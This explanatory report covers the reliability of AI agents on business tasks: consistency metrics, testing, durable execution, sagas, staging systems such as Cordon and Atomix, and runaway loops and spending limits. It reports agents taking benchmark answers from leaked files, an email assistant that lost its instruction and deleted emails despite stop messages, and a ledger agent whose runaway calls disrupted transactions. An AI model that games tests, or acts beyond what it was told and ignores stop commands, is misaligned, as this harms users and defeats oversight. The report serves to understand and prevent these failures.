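Outcome consistency barely changed from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5. The exact scores fit three runs per task, not the five in the paper's protocol. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 5 of the 26 tasks and Claude 3 Haiku on 7. On the other tasks, Claude 3 Haiku mostly failed every time, while GPT-5.5 mostly succeeded every time. That is a large improvement for a customer, but it barely affects this measure.

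Another reason the overall score understates progress is that it averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness on τ-bench was already 0.98 for Claude 3 Haiku. A third of the score therefore had almost no room to rise. The finding that consistency itself remains low is better supported than the comparison between the two trend lines.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved much more. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. But a shop that wants a person to check only the doubtful refunds also needs the agent to report lower confidence on the tasks it gets wrong. On GAIA, this ability has hardly improved, and it got worse in some of the newest models. High accuracy doesn't guarantee either property. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied the same framework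 to CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, and found an average success rate of 93% but an average stated confidence of 32%. No agent seemed better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

Recent models also break far fewer rules. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund, the kind of error that matters most in the kettle case. Severe violations were rare. When agents repeated a task, they tended to choose similar actions but in a different order. Reordering two lookups is harmless, but a refund should not come before its eligibility check.

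Nearly all models scored close to 1 on tool faults, but the test was mild. The harness injected a fault into 20% of calls and then retried up to three times. Going by the published pseudocode, only about 2% of calls would have returned a fault to the model. The harness also never simulated a call that takes effect but whose confirmation is lost, which is how a timeout can lead to a second refund. Rewording the instructions had a larger effect and caused pronounced drops on GAIA for several models.

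There were only 26 airline tasks, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points. Each test used a single harness, and a different one might have produced different results. The newest models tested date from spring 2026, and several stronger ones have appeared since.

### Newer models on business tasks

The 20-run experiment by Li and colleagues includes some of those later models. The last column below gives outcome consistency, which equals (2m − 1)² + 4v, where m is the average success rate and v is the variance of success rates between tasks. Its values are estimates from the published averages and standard errors.

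| Model | Average success | Tasks where all 20 runs succeed | Outcome consistency (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 0.86 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.49 |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs on average, and in all 20 runs on almost half of the tasks. If its success rate had been 66.5% on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on fewer than one task in a thousand, so its failures are heavily concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on more than twice as many tasks as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol despite having a lower average, so a company that chose between those two by average success would pick the less dependable one.

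Even so, the two most consistent models each failed at least once on more than half of the tasks. In the most extreme case, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks but every time on only 11%.

Systems scored higher on the customer-management tasks in Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), *CRM-Agent-Bench*. Sixteen systems attempted 555 tasks, and a run passed only if it met every applicable check on the actions, the reply and the final records. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, averaging 85.5% over three rounds, but it completed only 78.2% of tasks in all three. From the second round to the third, 30 tasks changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass, but the total number of passes stayed at 480, so the totals alone didn't show the changes.

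Customer support was by far the hardest of the nine areas, with an average score of 56%, and all sixteen systems did worse there than overall. But the ranking of areas varies from one test to another. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), which is based on workflow patterns at the software company Zapier, requires agents to work across several applications at once. When Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ran it in July, the share of objectives that agents met in finance was about half that in support or operations. GPT-5.5, which completed four-fifths of the airline tasks, scored 42.1%. Scores like these can help a company rule out weak models, but the company still needs to test the rest on its own tickets, tools and rules.

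### Will more capable models be reliable anyway?

One objection to all these measures is that capable models will become reliable without any special effort. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it would be right to state full confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Two models with the same accuracy below 100% can behave very differently. If a model always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its users can fix those tasks or route them elsewhere, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time.

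Some of the evidence supports the objection more than that reply suggests. The four most accurate agents in the Princeton tracker also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, and the most accurate agent on CORE-Bench was also the most consistent. Better models clearly remove many failures. But GPT-6 Astra became more consistent than GPT-5.6 Sol without a higher average, so neither measure can replace the other. A company deciding whether to let an agent pay refunds this year also has to judge the model it can use now, not a future one.

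### Tests before release

The basic test is to run the agent many times on a realistic sample of tasks. If it completes n independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Showing that fewer than 1% of refunds go wrong therefore takes about 300 clean runs, and showing fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000. Repeating the kettle ticket 300 times wouldn't show how the agent handles other tickets, and running close variants of it would be little better. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of company data work, treats the scenario as the unit when calculating the uncertainty of its results, because many of its tasks are reworded versions of 146 scenarios.

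Some failures persist across repeated runs. In one category of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which covers multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents had no task that they solved in all three attempts. In such cases, repeating the test helps identify tasks that the agent should not be given at all.

The test should use the settings planned for production. On Argo-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 17 points when its reasoning effort was raised from low to medium, so results at one setting are a poor guide to performance at a cheaper one. Each new model version needs the same tests.

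The company also has to check whether the agent completed the task correctly. Banerjee and colleagues describe an agent that processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply was fine, and it had made the required calls in the required order. Only a check of the customer's loyalty points, which stood at 310 instead of 155, exposed the duplicate. Across the sixteen systems, 650 runs passed the check on the reply but failed the task. Testing only for forbidden actions is also insufficient, because an agent that does nothing passes. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems avoided everything forbidden in 91.2% of runs but met all the requirements in only 66.8%.

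Agents can also pass a benchmark by looking up the answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that their harness had given agents access to files containing the correct GAIA answers, and that some agents had got them from websites. They closed these gaps before the final version. For a support agent, the equivalent would be a test database that still contains the refund a human employee issued for the same ticket.

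*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin and keeping the measures separate. A minimum chosen after the runs tends to end up just below whatever the agent achieved, and a combined score could let polite, quick replies make up for wrong refunds.

Fault injection tests what happens when something breaks. The tester makes tools time out, cuts off their replies, renames data fields and rewords requests, then checks the records as before. The faults should include calls that fail before taking effect and calls that fail afterwards, because the two look identical to the agent but need different responses. Past incidents, rebuilt as in ROGUE-AI, are also good test cases.

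Next, the agent can work on live tickets alongside the employees who handle them. The harness lets it read real data but records its refunds and emails instead of carrying them out. The company then compares these proposals with what the employees did. This method, often called shadow mode, uncovers requests that nobody thought to put in the test set. However, after the harness withholds the refund in step 3, it has to give the agent an invented result, so steps 4 and 5 no longer show how the agent would react to the real payment system. Employees also make mistakes, so someone has to examine the disagreements before counting them as the agent's errors.

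An agent needs to be more reliable the more it may do alone. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. By the catching formula, if employees review every proposed refund and stop 80% of the wrong ones, an agent that gets 5% wrong causes wrong payments in 1% of cases. Without the review, the agent would need an error rate of 1% to do equally well. A shop could start by reviewing every refund, stop reviewing small ones once the agent's record supports that, and require a longer record before raising the limit.

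## Staging, undoing and resuming a task

Suppose the support agent has refunded $80 for the broken kettle, but its machine restarts before it can update the customer record. If the prototype leaves the task where it stopped, the customer gets $80 without an explanation, and an employee may later refund the order again. If it starts the ticket from the beginning, the model reads the same complaint, finds no refund in the customer record, and may well issue a second one.

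Databases have long solved a simpler version of this problem with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. This works because one piece of software stores all the data and can undo an incomplete group. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking State Footprints* that an agent's task may edit files, write to a database and call a web service, each of which keeps versions in its own way, if at all. The payment provider, the customer database and the mail server share no undo function.

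Production systems have to use partial substitutes. They can save progress so that the task can resume, offset steps that have already taken effect, or hold effects back until the whole task passes a check.

### Resuming from saved steps

Durable execution means saving the result of each completed step outside the process, so that a restarted task can resume after the last saved step. Temporal (2025), which sells durable execution software, says that OpenAI's web version of Codex and Replit's Agent 3 run on it.

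Temporal's software divides a program into a workflow, which is the code that decides what happens next, and activities, which are the calls to anything outside that code. In an agent, the loop is the workflow, and every model call and tool call is an activity. Only two lines of the basic loop have to change:

```
context = [instructions, tool_descriptions, task]
repeat up to MAX_STEPS times:
    reply = saved(ask_model, context)
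    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply
    result = saved(run_tool, reply.tool_call)
    append reply.tool_call to context
    append result to context

function saved(action, input):
    if the history has a result for this position:
        return that result                # nothing runs
    result = action(input)
    write result to the history
    return result
```

When the machine restarts in the kettle case, the history looks like this:

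| Position | Activity | Saved result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask the model | Read the ticket |
| 2 | Run the tool | Text of the ticket |
| 3 | Ask the model | Look up order 4417 |
| 4 | Run the tool | Order details |
| 5 | Ask the model | Refund $80 on order 4417 |
| 6 | Run the tool | Refund issued, with its reference number |
| 7 | Ask the model | Update the customer record |
| 8 | Run the tool | (nothing yet) |

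A new process runs the loop from the top. For positions 1 to 7, it uses the saved results to rebuild the exact context without contacting the model or the payment service. The history has no result for position 8, so the process executes that step and continues from there. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* describes the same sequence. When a worker process dies, the Temporal service waits for a timeout (10 seconds by default) and hands the task to another worker, which reruns the code and matches each command against the history.

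The matching only works if the loop's own code is deterministic, meaning that the same input and saved results always lead to the same commands. In the walkthrough's example of a failure, a workflow draws a random number. The first run draws 84 and starts a timer, but the replay draws 14, skips the timer and requests something else. That command doesn't match the history, so the replay can't continue. A developer who changes the loop's code while tasks are in progress can cause the same mismatch.

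Model output isn't deterministic, so a resumed task has to take it from the history too. Temporal gives the example of an AI travel agent that books flights to Whistler in Canada and crashes before finding a hotel. When the task restarts from the beginning, the model chooses Japan, and somebody has to cancel the flights to Whistler. Setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't solve this. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that rounding differences that depend on how the provider batches requests still change the output, and that some frontier models may not accept a temperature setting.

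Even a tiny difference between an original request and its repeat can cause a duplicate payment. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that recognised repeated payments by their reference number. After the transfer, the harness restored the agent to a checkpoint from just before it. The model requested the same payment but made up a new reference number, and the bank paid again. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one.

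The experiment used one model and one simulated bank, so other set-ups may not fail every time. But it shows that asking the model again can defeat an idempotency key, which is an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries out the request at most once. The harness should therefore create the key itself. Mraz and colleagues propose deriving it from a task identifier that stays the same after a restart.

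The harness needs the key because the history can miss a completed step. For example, the process might die after the payment service has issued the refund but before the harness has saved the result at position 6. Temporal's *Activity Definition* warns that the activity then runs again, because the history doesn't show that it succeeded. If the harness sends the original key again, the payment service can recognise the repeat.

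After an interruption, some products may rerun much more than one call. LlamaIndex's *durable workflows* says that an interrupted step restarts from the top, and Mistral warns that a step that fails midway may have taken partial effect before the retry. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, LangGraph resumes from the beginning of a "node", a block of code that can contain several calls, so developers have to wrap each side effect separately. The fastest of LangGraph's three durability modes saves only when a run ends or pauses, so it can't recover from a crash in the middle. A company that buys "durable execution" should kill the process at various points in a test refund and check that exactly one payment is made.

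Saved results can also go out of date. The order details are probably still correct if the agent resumes after ten seconds, but after a weekend an employee may already have sent a replacement kettle. Mraz and colleagues suggest reusing a result only if nothing it was based on has changed, which requires recording what each step read.

They also discuss giving a fresh agent the list of completed steps and letting it inspect the systems and finish the job. This could handle the replacement kettle better than an exact replay, and should work better as models improve. It still requires a reliable record of what happened and tools that can show whether the refund exists. Mraz and colleagues expect companies to give stronger models longer tasks with more consequential side effects, which would leave more to recover after a crash.

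Harnesses can also use the same history to return a task to an earlier point on purpose. *AgentRewind* (2026) reuses saved results up to a chosen point, so earlier side effects don't happen twice. It then restores the files to their state at that point and makes a new model call from there. But restoring the files to a point before the refund doesn't bring the money back.

### Offsetting completed steps

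*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses database transactions that run so long that they delay shorter ones. It proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

If T1, T2 and so on are the steps and C1, C2 and so on are their compensating actions, a saga whose fourth step fails runs like this:

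```
T1, T2, T3, (T4 fails), C3, C2, C1
```

The compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Each is a new action with its own effects and does not always restore the original state. In the kettle case, steps 1 and 2 only read data, so they need no compensation.

| Step | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Refund $80 | Charge the customer $80 | Two entries on a bank statement, or a debt if the charge fails |
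| 4. Update the customer record | Write the old value back | Nothing, if the harness saved the old value and nobody has changed the record since |
| 5. Email the customer | Send a correction | The customer has read both emails |

Only step 4 comes close to a real undo, and nobody can unsend the email.

The agent also shouldn't always offset the earlier steps when a later one fails. If the refund was correct and the customer database is offline, the agent should try step 4 again later, because charging the customer would turn a small problem into a complaint. Compensation makes sense when the task was a mistake, for instance because the shop had already sent a replacement, though even then the shop may prefer to lose $80 than to charge the customer.

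A programmer can reduce the need for compensation by putting the easiest steps to reverse first and the email last. In an agent loop, the harness would have to enforce this order.

Sagas also let other people see a half-finished task. If the shop closes its daily accounts between the refund and the compensating charge, those accounts include a refund that the shop later reverses.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. In its travel example, each flight, hotel or train booking has a matching cancellation. The system records which bookings depend on which others so it can work out what to cancel, and in what order, after a failure. It also saves the inputs, outputs and reasons for each step, because a cancellation may need a confirmation number that is no longer in the model's context. Separate agents validate the plans.

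The experiments tested a different part of the system, using planning problems such as rescheduling a family's Thanksgiving dinner when one guest's flight lands three hours late. Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a new schedule that left the oven unattended, although the instructions said that someone had to stay home. SagaLLM keeps such constraints outside the main conversation and checks new plans against them. This is useful, but the experiments provide little evidence about whether a payment provider will accept a compensating charge.

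Researchers have generally paid less attention to recovery than to memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It found that the literature concentrates on accumulating and retrieving that information, and it calls rollback "the rarest capability".

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of compensation. The workflows tested included an email that should go out only if the task succeeded. The researchers made the tasks fail in five ways, including a tool error and a timeout, and counted the emails sent anyway.

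| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and run again | 200 |
| Atomix, which holds the email until the task succeeds | 0 |

Each of the four methods delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two methods besides Atomix also held emails back and sent no unwanted ones, so the result supports waiting before sending more than it supports Atomix itself.

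### Holding effects until the end

Staging means holding back a proposed side effect until it passes a check. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stages an entire task this way, using software that sits between the harness and the tools and intercepts each call.

1. Changes to local files go to a shadow copy. The agent sees its own edits when it reads the files again, but the real files stay as they were.
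2. Actions that reach the outside world, such as messages and requests to other services, go into a queue called the outbox.
3. For each result, Cordon records which earlier results contributed to it.
4. Before anything takes effect, a validator checks the files, the queue and the recorded connections together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policy.
5. If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the queue. If it fails, Cordon discards both. It can also hold a particular action until a person approves it.

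Chen and colleagues illustrate the third step with an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads application logs that contain an API key, a secret that gives software access to a service. It summarises the logs, writes a note on how to fix the outage, and prepares a message for the engineers' Slack channel. Each call looks reasonable on its own, because the agent has to read the logs and the engineers expect a message.

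```
log containing a key  →  summary  →  Slack message
```

A filter that scans outgoing messages can catch the key in its original form but may miss it if the summary contains an encoded or reworded version. A check on the Slack call alone can't show where the text came from. Cordon has recorded the whole path, and one of its rules forbids any path from a secret to a recipient without authorisation.

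Taken literally, that rule also blocks a harmless summary that omits the key, unless the channel is authorised or a person approves the message. Tracking where data came from is safer than searching for known secrets, but it will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

In the kettle example, the refund and the email would wait in the outbox. The record update would probably wait there too, because the shadow copy covers only files and some configuration settings, and a shop's customer database is usually a separate service. If someone had written a rule for it, the validator could then compare the order number in the refund with the one in the ticket before any money moved.

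Cordon also has rules for recovering from its own crashes. If it stops before a task has run anything, it aborts the task. If it stops during the final check, it runs the check again. If it stops while copying approved changes, it uses a saved list to finish the job or roll it back. If a command was partly complete when Cordon stopped, it leaves the task for a person to review, because it can't determine how far the command got. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

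### What the Cordon tests measured

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which an agent would do something harmful, such as deleting many files or sending out data derived from a secret. Cordon stopped all 45 harmful effects, all of which went through when there was no protection. Defences adapted from existing approaches stopped 14, detected 5 only after the damage, and missed 26.

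The researchers built the 45 workflows themselves by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, so many of the cases are similar. The rules Cordon enforces also define what counts as a violation in such tests, which gives it an advantage over defences designed for other purposes. The existing defences were the researchers' own adaptations, and all ran with one model in one commercial agent product. The test is good evidence that checking a whole task can catch combinations that separate checks miss. It can't show that Cordon would stop every harmful task in a real company, where some harm may fall outside Cordon's rules.

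Cordon didn't noticeably interfere with harmless work. In subsets of two standard tests, agents scored 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, and 100% either way on Terminal-Bench.

Cordon undid local changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds because it only had to discard a shadow copy. The measurements come from 15 trials of five scripted failures, without any model calls. With Cordon, the agent could continue its work after all 15 trials. The best of the Git-based alternatives, which restore files from a version-control system, managed 12 because it didn't restore file permissions in one scenario. Cordon took longer than Git when the time included the failed step and the test of whether work could continue (179 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 111). Neither time matters much next to a model call that takes seconds, and Cordon had the advantage of leaving nothing behind.

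On the risky workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when the test policy approved every flagged action. When the policy rejected them, the average was 23.6 seconds, partly because Cordon ended some harmful runs early. These times include waiting for approval, but a real supervisor could easily take an hour to respond.

All these protections end at release. Once Cordon has sent a message, it can only record what happened and support compensation. Cordon also can't stage actions that bypass it, such as those taken through a plug-in whose effects it can't observe.

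### When a later step needs the real result

Staging is simple if the agent doesn't need a result from the staged action. In the kettle case, the email should include the refund's reference number, but a queued refund doesn't have one yet, and the harness still has to return something to the model.

Atomix returns an acknowledgement that the action is queued. The model may then write "we have refunded $80" in an email, which is false at that moment. If the task aborts, the email never goes out, so no harm follows. If the task passes but the payment provider refuses the refund at release, the email is wrong. The release program should therefore issue the refund first and send the email only after the refund succeeds. It can also insert the reference number before sending the email, if the model has left a placeholder for it.

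A placeholder doesn't help when the agent needs the real result to decide what to do next. For example, the agent might offer store credit if the customer's card has expired, but it can't learn that from a refund that hasn't reached the provider.

Mohammadi and colleagues address this by having Atomix run some actions immediately and delay others. In their travel example, Atomix reserves the hotel, flight and car right away, so the agent gets real confirmations, but delays the confirmation email. If the task fails, it cancels the reservations. Cancelling may incur a fee, and the hotel sees a booking that later disappears, but the agent can plan with real prices and availability.

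This depends on putting each action in the right class. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email, 300 of 500 unwanted emails went out. The labels that MCP servers attach to their tools could be a starting point, but they are only hints, so a company would have to check them for any tool that sends messages or makes payments.

A service can also offer a tentative version of an action. In the try-confirm-cancel pattern, the first request reserves the result, and a second confirms or cancels it. A payment provider that supported this for refunds could check the card and return a real reference number without moving any money. Mraz and colleagues want outside services to make such tentative writes the default or provide a compensating action.

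They leave open how long a service should keep a reservation. An agent's task may run for hours, and an approval may take longer, so slow but legitimate tasks fail if reservations expire quickly. But reservations that last for days let abandoned tasks tie up hotel rooms and money.

If the service offers nothing like this, the company can split the task. The agent prepares the refund, a check releases it, and the agent then continues with the real result. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend grouping only the actions that have to take effect together, usually one phase of the agent's work and seldom a whole long task. After splitting the task, the company can no longer check everything at once. That seems acceptable in the kettle case, because whether the refund is correct does not depend on the email. In the Slack case, separating the log from the message would be a bad choice unless the second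 part inherited the record of where the summary came from.

Another problem with waiting is that circumstances can change. While the agent's refund sits in the queue, an employee may refund the same order by hand, so the release program should read the order again before it pays. Atomix automates a similar check. It records what each task has read and aborts the task if another task has since changed that data. In a test with four agents cancelling or changing the same orders, locking the data only during each call allowed about five conflicting changes per run, while Atomix allowed none in 100 runs.

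Mraz and colleagues found the same kind of conflict among coding agents. Running the parts of one job in parallel cut the time by about 40%, but the agents overwrote or broke one another's work. A repaired plan that accounted for the dependencies between parts succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running them in sequence.

### What each design guarantees

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) redefines the four standard guarantees of a database transaction, known as ACID, for agents. Atomicity means that effects become visible only after the required steps and checks succeed. Consistency means that the result fits the task and the evidence. Isolation means that parallel tasks don't interfere with one another. Durability means that committed results and the records needed for recovery survive a crash.

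Discarding failed intermediate work can improve an agent's answers as well as protect files. One data-analysis agent works in short cycles of exploring, executing and checking. If a cycle fails the check, the agent tries again, and the failed attempt's files and messages never reach the main workspace or the agent's memory. On 104 data-analysis tasks, with both systems using the Qwen3.5 model, this agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code scored 64.0%. In one of the six subject areas, keeping failed attempts lowered the agent's score from 90.0% to 78.3%.

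However, not all of this is strictly guaranteed. The check relies partly on a small language model's confidence estimate, which can be wrong, and the agent's scores still varied between runs. The design can still ensure that a rejected attempt leaves no trace in the workspace. Sun and colleagues promise to roll back or compensate for only recoverable effects, and their experiments involved no payments or messages.

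| Design | If the task fails | Payments and messages | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Runs the compensating action for each completed step | Take effect at once | Planning problems |
| Agentic Transaction | Discards the failed attempt and retries | Compensated where possible | Data analysis |
| Atomix | Compensates reversible actions and discards waiting ones | Irreversible ones wait | Simulated business tasks with injected faults |
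| Cordon | Discards the shadow copy and the queue | All wait | 45 risky workflows |

The designs solve different problems, and no test has compared all four. Atomix has the most relevant evidence for the kettle case, because its tests used τ-bench's retail tasks and included calls that took effect but failed before returning an answer. The Princeton fault test left out such calls. With faults in 30% of calls, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving errors behind. Returning to a checkpoint did about as well, with 16 of 30 (53%), while the other methods completed at most 7%. On this test alone, a company would have little reason to choose Atomix over checkpoints. The argument for Atomix comes from the email results, in which checkpoints let 200 unwanted emails through.

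Atomix is also a prototype that runs in a single process. Its researchers don't claim that it prevents every duplicate after a crash, and they have checked this protection only with small automated tests.

Even a perfect implementation would have trouble with two irreversible actions. Atomix releases them one after the other, so the mail server may reject the email after the refund has gone out. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no software placed above the tools can prevent this, because prevention would require a commit procedure that both the payment provider and the mail server support. The task is then half finished, as in the prototype, but it is much easier to recover because the approved actions are on a list. A short deterministic program can save its progress through that list and retry the email without calling the model again.

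## Moving control of the loop from the model into code

In the basic loop, the model makes almost all the decisions. It picks the next tool and fills in the parameters, judges whether a result is good enough, decides whether to retry after an error, and ends the task by replying without a tool call. The harness only limits the number of steps. When a program retries a failed email without calling the model, code makes the retry decision instead.

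Production systems usually leave tasks that depend on meaning to the model, such as working out what the customer wants and wording the reply. They use code to control when the agent stops, how often it retries, which actions it may take at a given point, and when a person takes over. In Alenezi's reference design, for example, a run that reaches its limit escalates to a person.

### How loops run away

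A loop runs away when each result gives the model a reason to continue and no limit in the code stops it. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 open-source agent projects for such loops. Their software traces every path in the code that leads back to another model or tool call, then checks whether a fixed limit applies to that path. It flagged 74 loops, and the researchers manually confirmed 68 of them across 47 projects.

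Unlimited retries were the most common pattern, with 17 cases. In the LiteRAG project, a planner requests a plan from the model until the reply has the right format, discarding the error after each failed attempt. Another 16 cases involved repeated tool calls. A sample assistant from Nvidia responds to an empty reply by adding "Respond with a real output" to the context and calling the model again, so each failure makes the next attempt more expensive.

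The 47 projects are fewer than 1% of those searched. The researchers read the code but didn't run it, so they showed only that these loops could continue indefinitely. On the other hand, the method can't detect an agent that keeps trying different things without getting anywhere.

In 14 cases, agents could keep answering each other. If one agent ends its message with a question, the other replies, and each reply looks reasonable on its own. A step limit on each agent may not help, because the count can restart with every new message, so the limit has to cover the whole conversation.

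A widely repeated story of this kind concerns a group of agents in late 2025. According to a newsletter from the vendor TinyFish, one agent produced analysis and another kept requesting more for 264 hours (11 days), at a cost of $47,000. The team could reportedly see the activity but could not stop it from software. The amount is doubtful, because the weekly costs in one retelling cover four weeks instead of 11 days and add up to only $25,658.

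Retries can also multiply across layers of software. Suppose the payment library tries each request three times, the refund tool calls the library three times, and the model calls the tool three times:

```
requests = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
```

Each layer's retry limit is low, but together the layers send 27 requests to a service that may be failing because it is overloaded. If the refund went through and only the confirmation was lost, some of those requests could issue the refund again unless they all carry the same idempotency key. The usual remedy is to let only one layer retry and have the others pass the failure on.

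### The cost of a growing context

Long runs are expensive because the harness resends the whole context at every step. If each step adds c tokens, the model reads c tokens at step 1, 2c at step 2, and nc at step n. The total is:

```
tokens read = c + 2c + ... + nc = c × n(n + 1) / 2
```

If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the context, the model processes 2,000 × 1,275, or about 2.6 million, tokens over 50 steps, although the final context holds only 100,000. Doubling the run to 100 steps raises the total to about 10 million.

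Caching lowers the price, because providers charge less for text they have already processed. Let r be the price of a cached token as a fraction of the full price. Each step then pays full price for its c new tokens and the reduced price for the rest:

```
cost in full-price tokens = cn + r × c × n(n − 1) / 2
```

If r is one tenth, the 50 steps cost as much as 345,000 full-price tokens, about 86% less than without caching. But the cost still grows faster than the number of steps. A run of 200 steps would cost nearly 13 times as much as one of 50. The discount also applies only to text that is unchanged from the beginning of the context, so if the harness edits an early part, everything after the edit is charged at full price.

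An agent can run up these costs just by waiting. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* describes a "goal mode" in OpenAI's Codex that restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn. While a slow job ran, the model reprocessed hundreds of thousands of tokens of context each time it checked on the job. Goal mode accounted for 52 of the firm's 3,808 sessions but half of its input tokens. Those sessions probably included the firm's longest tasks, so waiting can't explain all of their disproportionate token use. Still, ordinary code can check on a job once a minute at almost no cost and call the model when the job finishes.

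### Documented cases of runaway spending

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of overspending from the public issue trackers of open-source agent projects. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries, in a wider set of 110 that also includes requests for missing budget features. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the feature that shortens the context. The most expensive case cost a user about $2,150.

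These sums are much smaller than the ones in headlines. But companies seldom post their bills on public issue trackers, so the collection may miss the largest losses. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by Google's security firm Mandiant that includes one of these larger losses. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details second-hand. A financial company's agent was correcting its accounting ledger when it encountered a corrupted empty value, and the tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to repair the record, made over 15,000 calls in less than an hour, and disrupted live transactions.

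That is more than four calls per second. A single loop that waits for each reply could hardly make calls that fast, so many were probably running at once. A spending limit shared by all runs would have prevented the bill, but a step limit on each run might not have.

A prepaid balance may not limit spending either. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) describes how an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, head of the billing company Maxio, used up $1,000 over a weekend. Whenever the balance reached zero, the account charged Jenkins's card another $1,000 and the agent continued.

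### Instructions lost from a long context

A small context window used to end some runaway loops by accident. As TinyFish points out, the context filled up, the provider returned an error and the run stopped. Windows now hold from 200,000 to over a million tokens, and many harnesses avoid the error by replacing older context with a summary, which is called compaction. This lets a long task continue, but the summary can omit something important.

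In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an assistant built on OpenClaw to a personal inbox. Yue told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to." The assistant had followed this instruction for weeks in a small test inbox. In Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost. The assistant then began deleting emails.

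TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, while Fortune (2026) reports that the whole inbox was deleted. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. The explanation is Yue's own, but it fits the facts well, since the test inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction. A company testing an agent should therefore include tasks long enough to make the harness shorten the context.

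Yue also sent three messages in about two minutes telling the assistant to stop. It carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. In a plain loop, a stop message is just more text for the model to interpret, and the model may not receive it until the current work ends. A stop command should go to the harness, which can refuse further tool calls whatever the model produces.

The same reasoning applies to a rule in the original instruction, which works only if it is still in the context, the model connects it with the next step, and the model then follows it. Keeping the rule in a part of the context that the harness never shortens ensures only that it is still there. In the ROGUE-AI experiments, most of the selected sessions remained harmful when a rule was restated in the user's message.

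A rule in the harness applies to every call:

```
before each tool call:
    if the call deletes an email and the user has not approved that deletion:
        refuse the call
```

The harness stores the record of approved deletions in its own storage, which compaction doesn't touch. The prompt should still state the rule so the model doesn't waste steps on calls the harness will refuse. Some rules, such as an instruction to apologise without admitting legal fault, have to stay in the prompt because code can't easily check them.

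### Limits that end a run

No single limit catches every runaway loop. The values below are examples for the refund agent, which needs six model calls to handle the kettle case.

| Control | Example rule | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | Stop after 15 model calls per ticket | A few very expensive calls |
| Time limit | Stop after five minutes | A burst of fast calls |
| Spending limit | Refuse a call that could take the ticket's model costs above $1 | Cheap calls with expensive side effects |
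| Repeated-call check | Stop at the third identical call within ten steps | Calls that differ slightly each time |
| Circuit breaker | After five failures in a row, block the tool for one minute | Calls that succeed but achieve nothing |

The main agent frameworks already offer step limits. Hou and colleagues found that developers leave them out, set them too loosely or put them outside the part of the code that repeats.

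A step limit also says little about money, because one step can cost a hundred times as much as another. A spending limit should estimate the most that the next call could cost and check it in advance:

```
allow the call only if
    spent + reserved for calls in progress + maximum cost of this call ≤ budget
```

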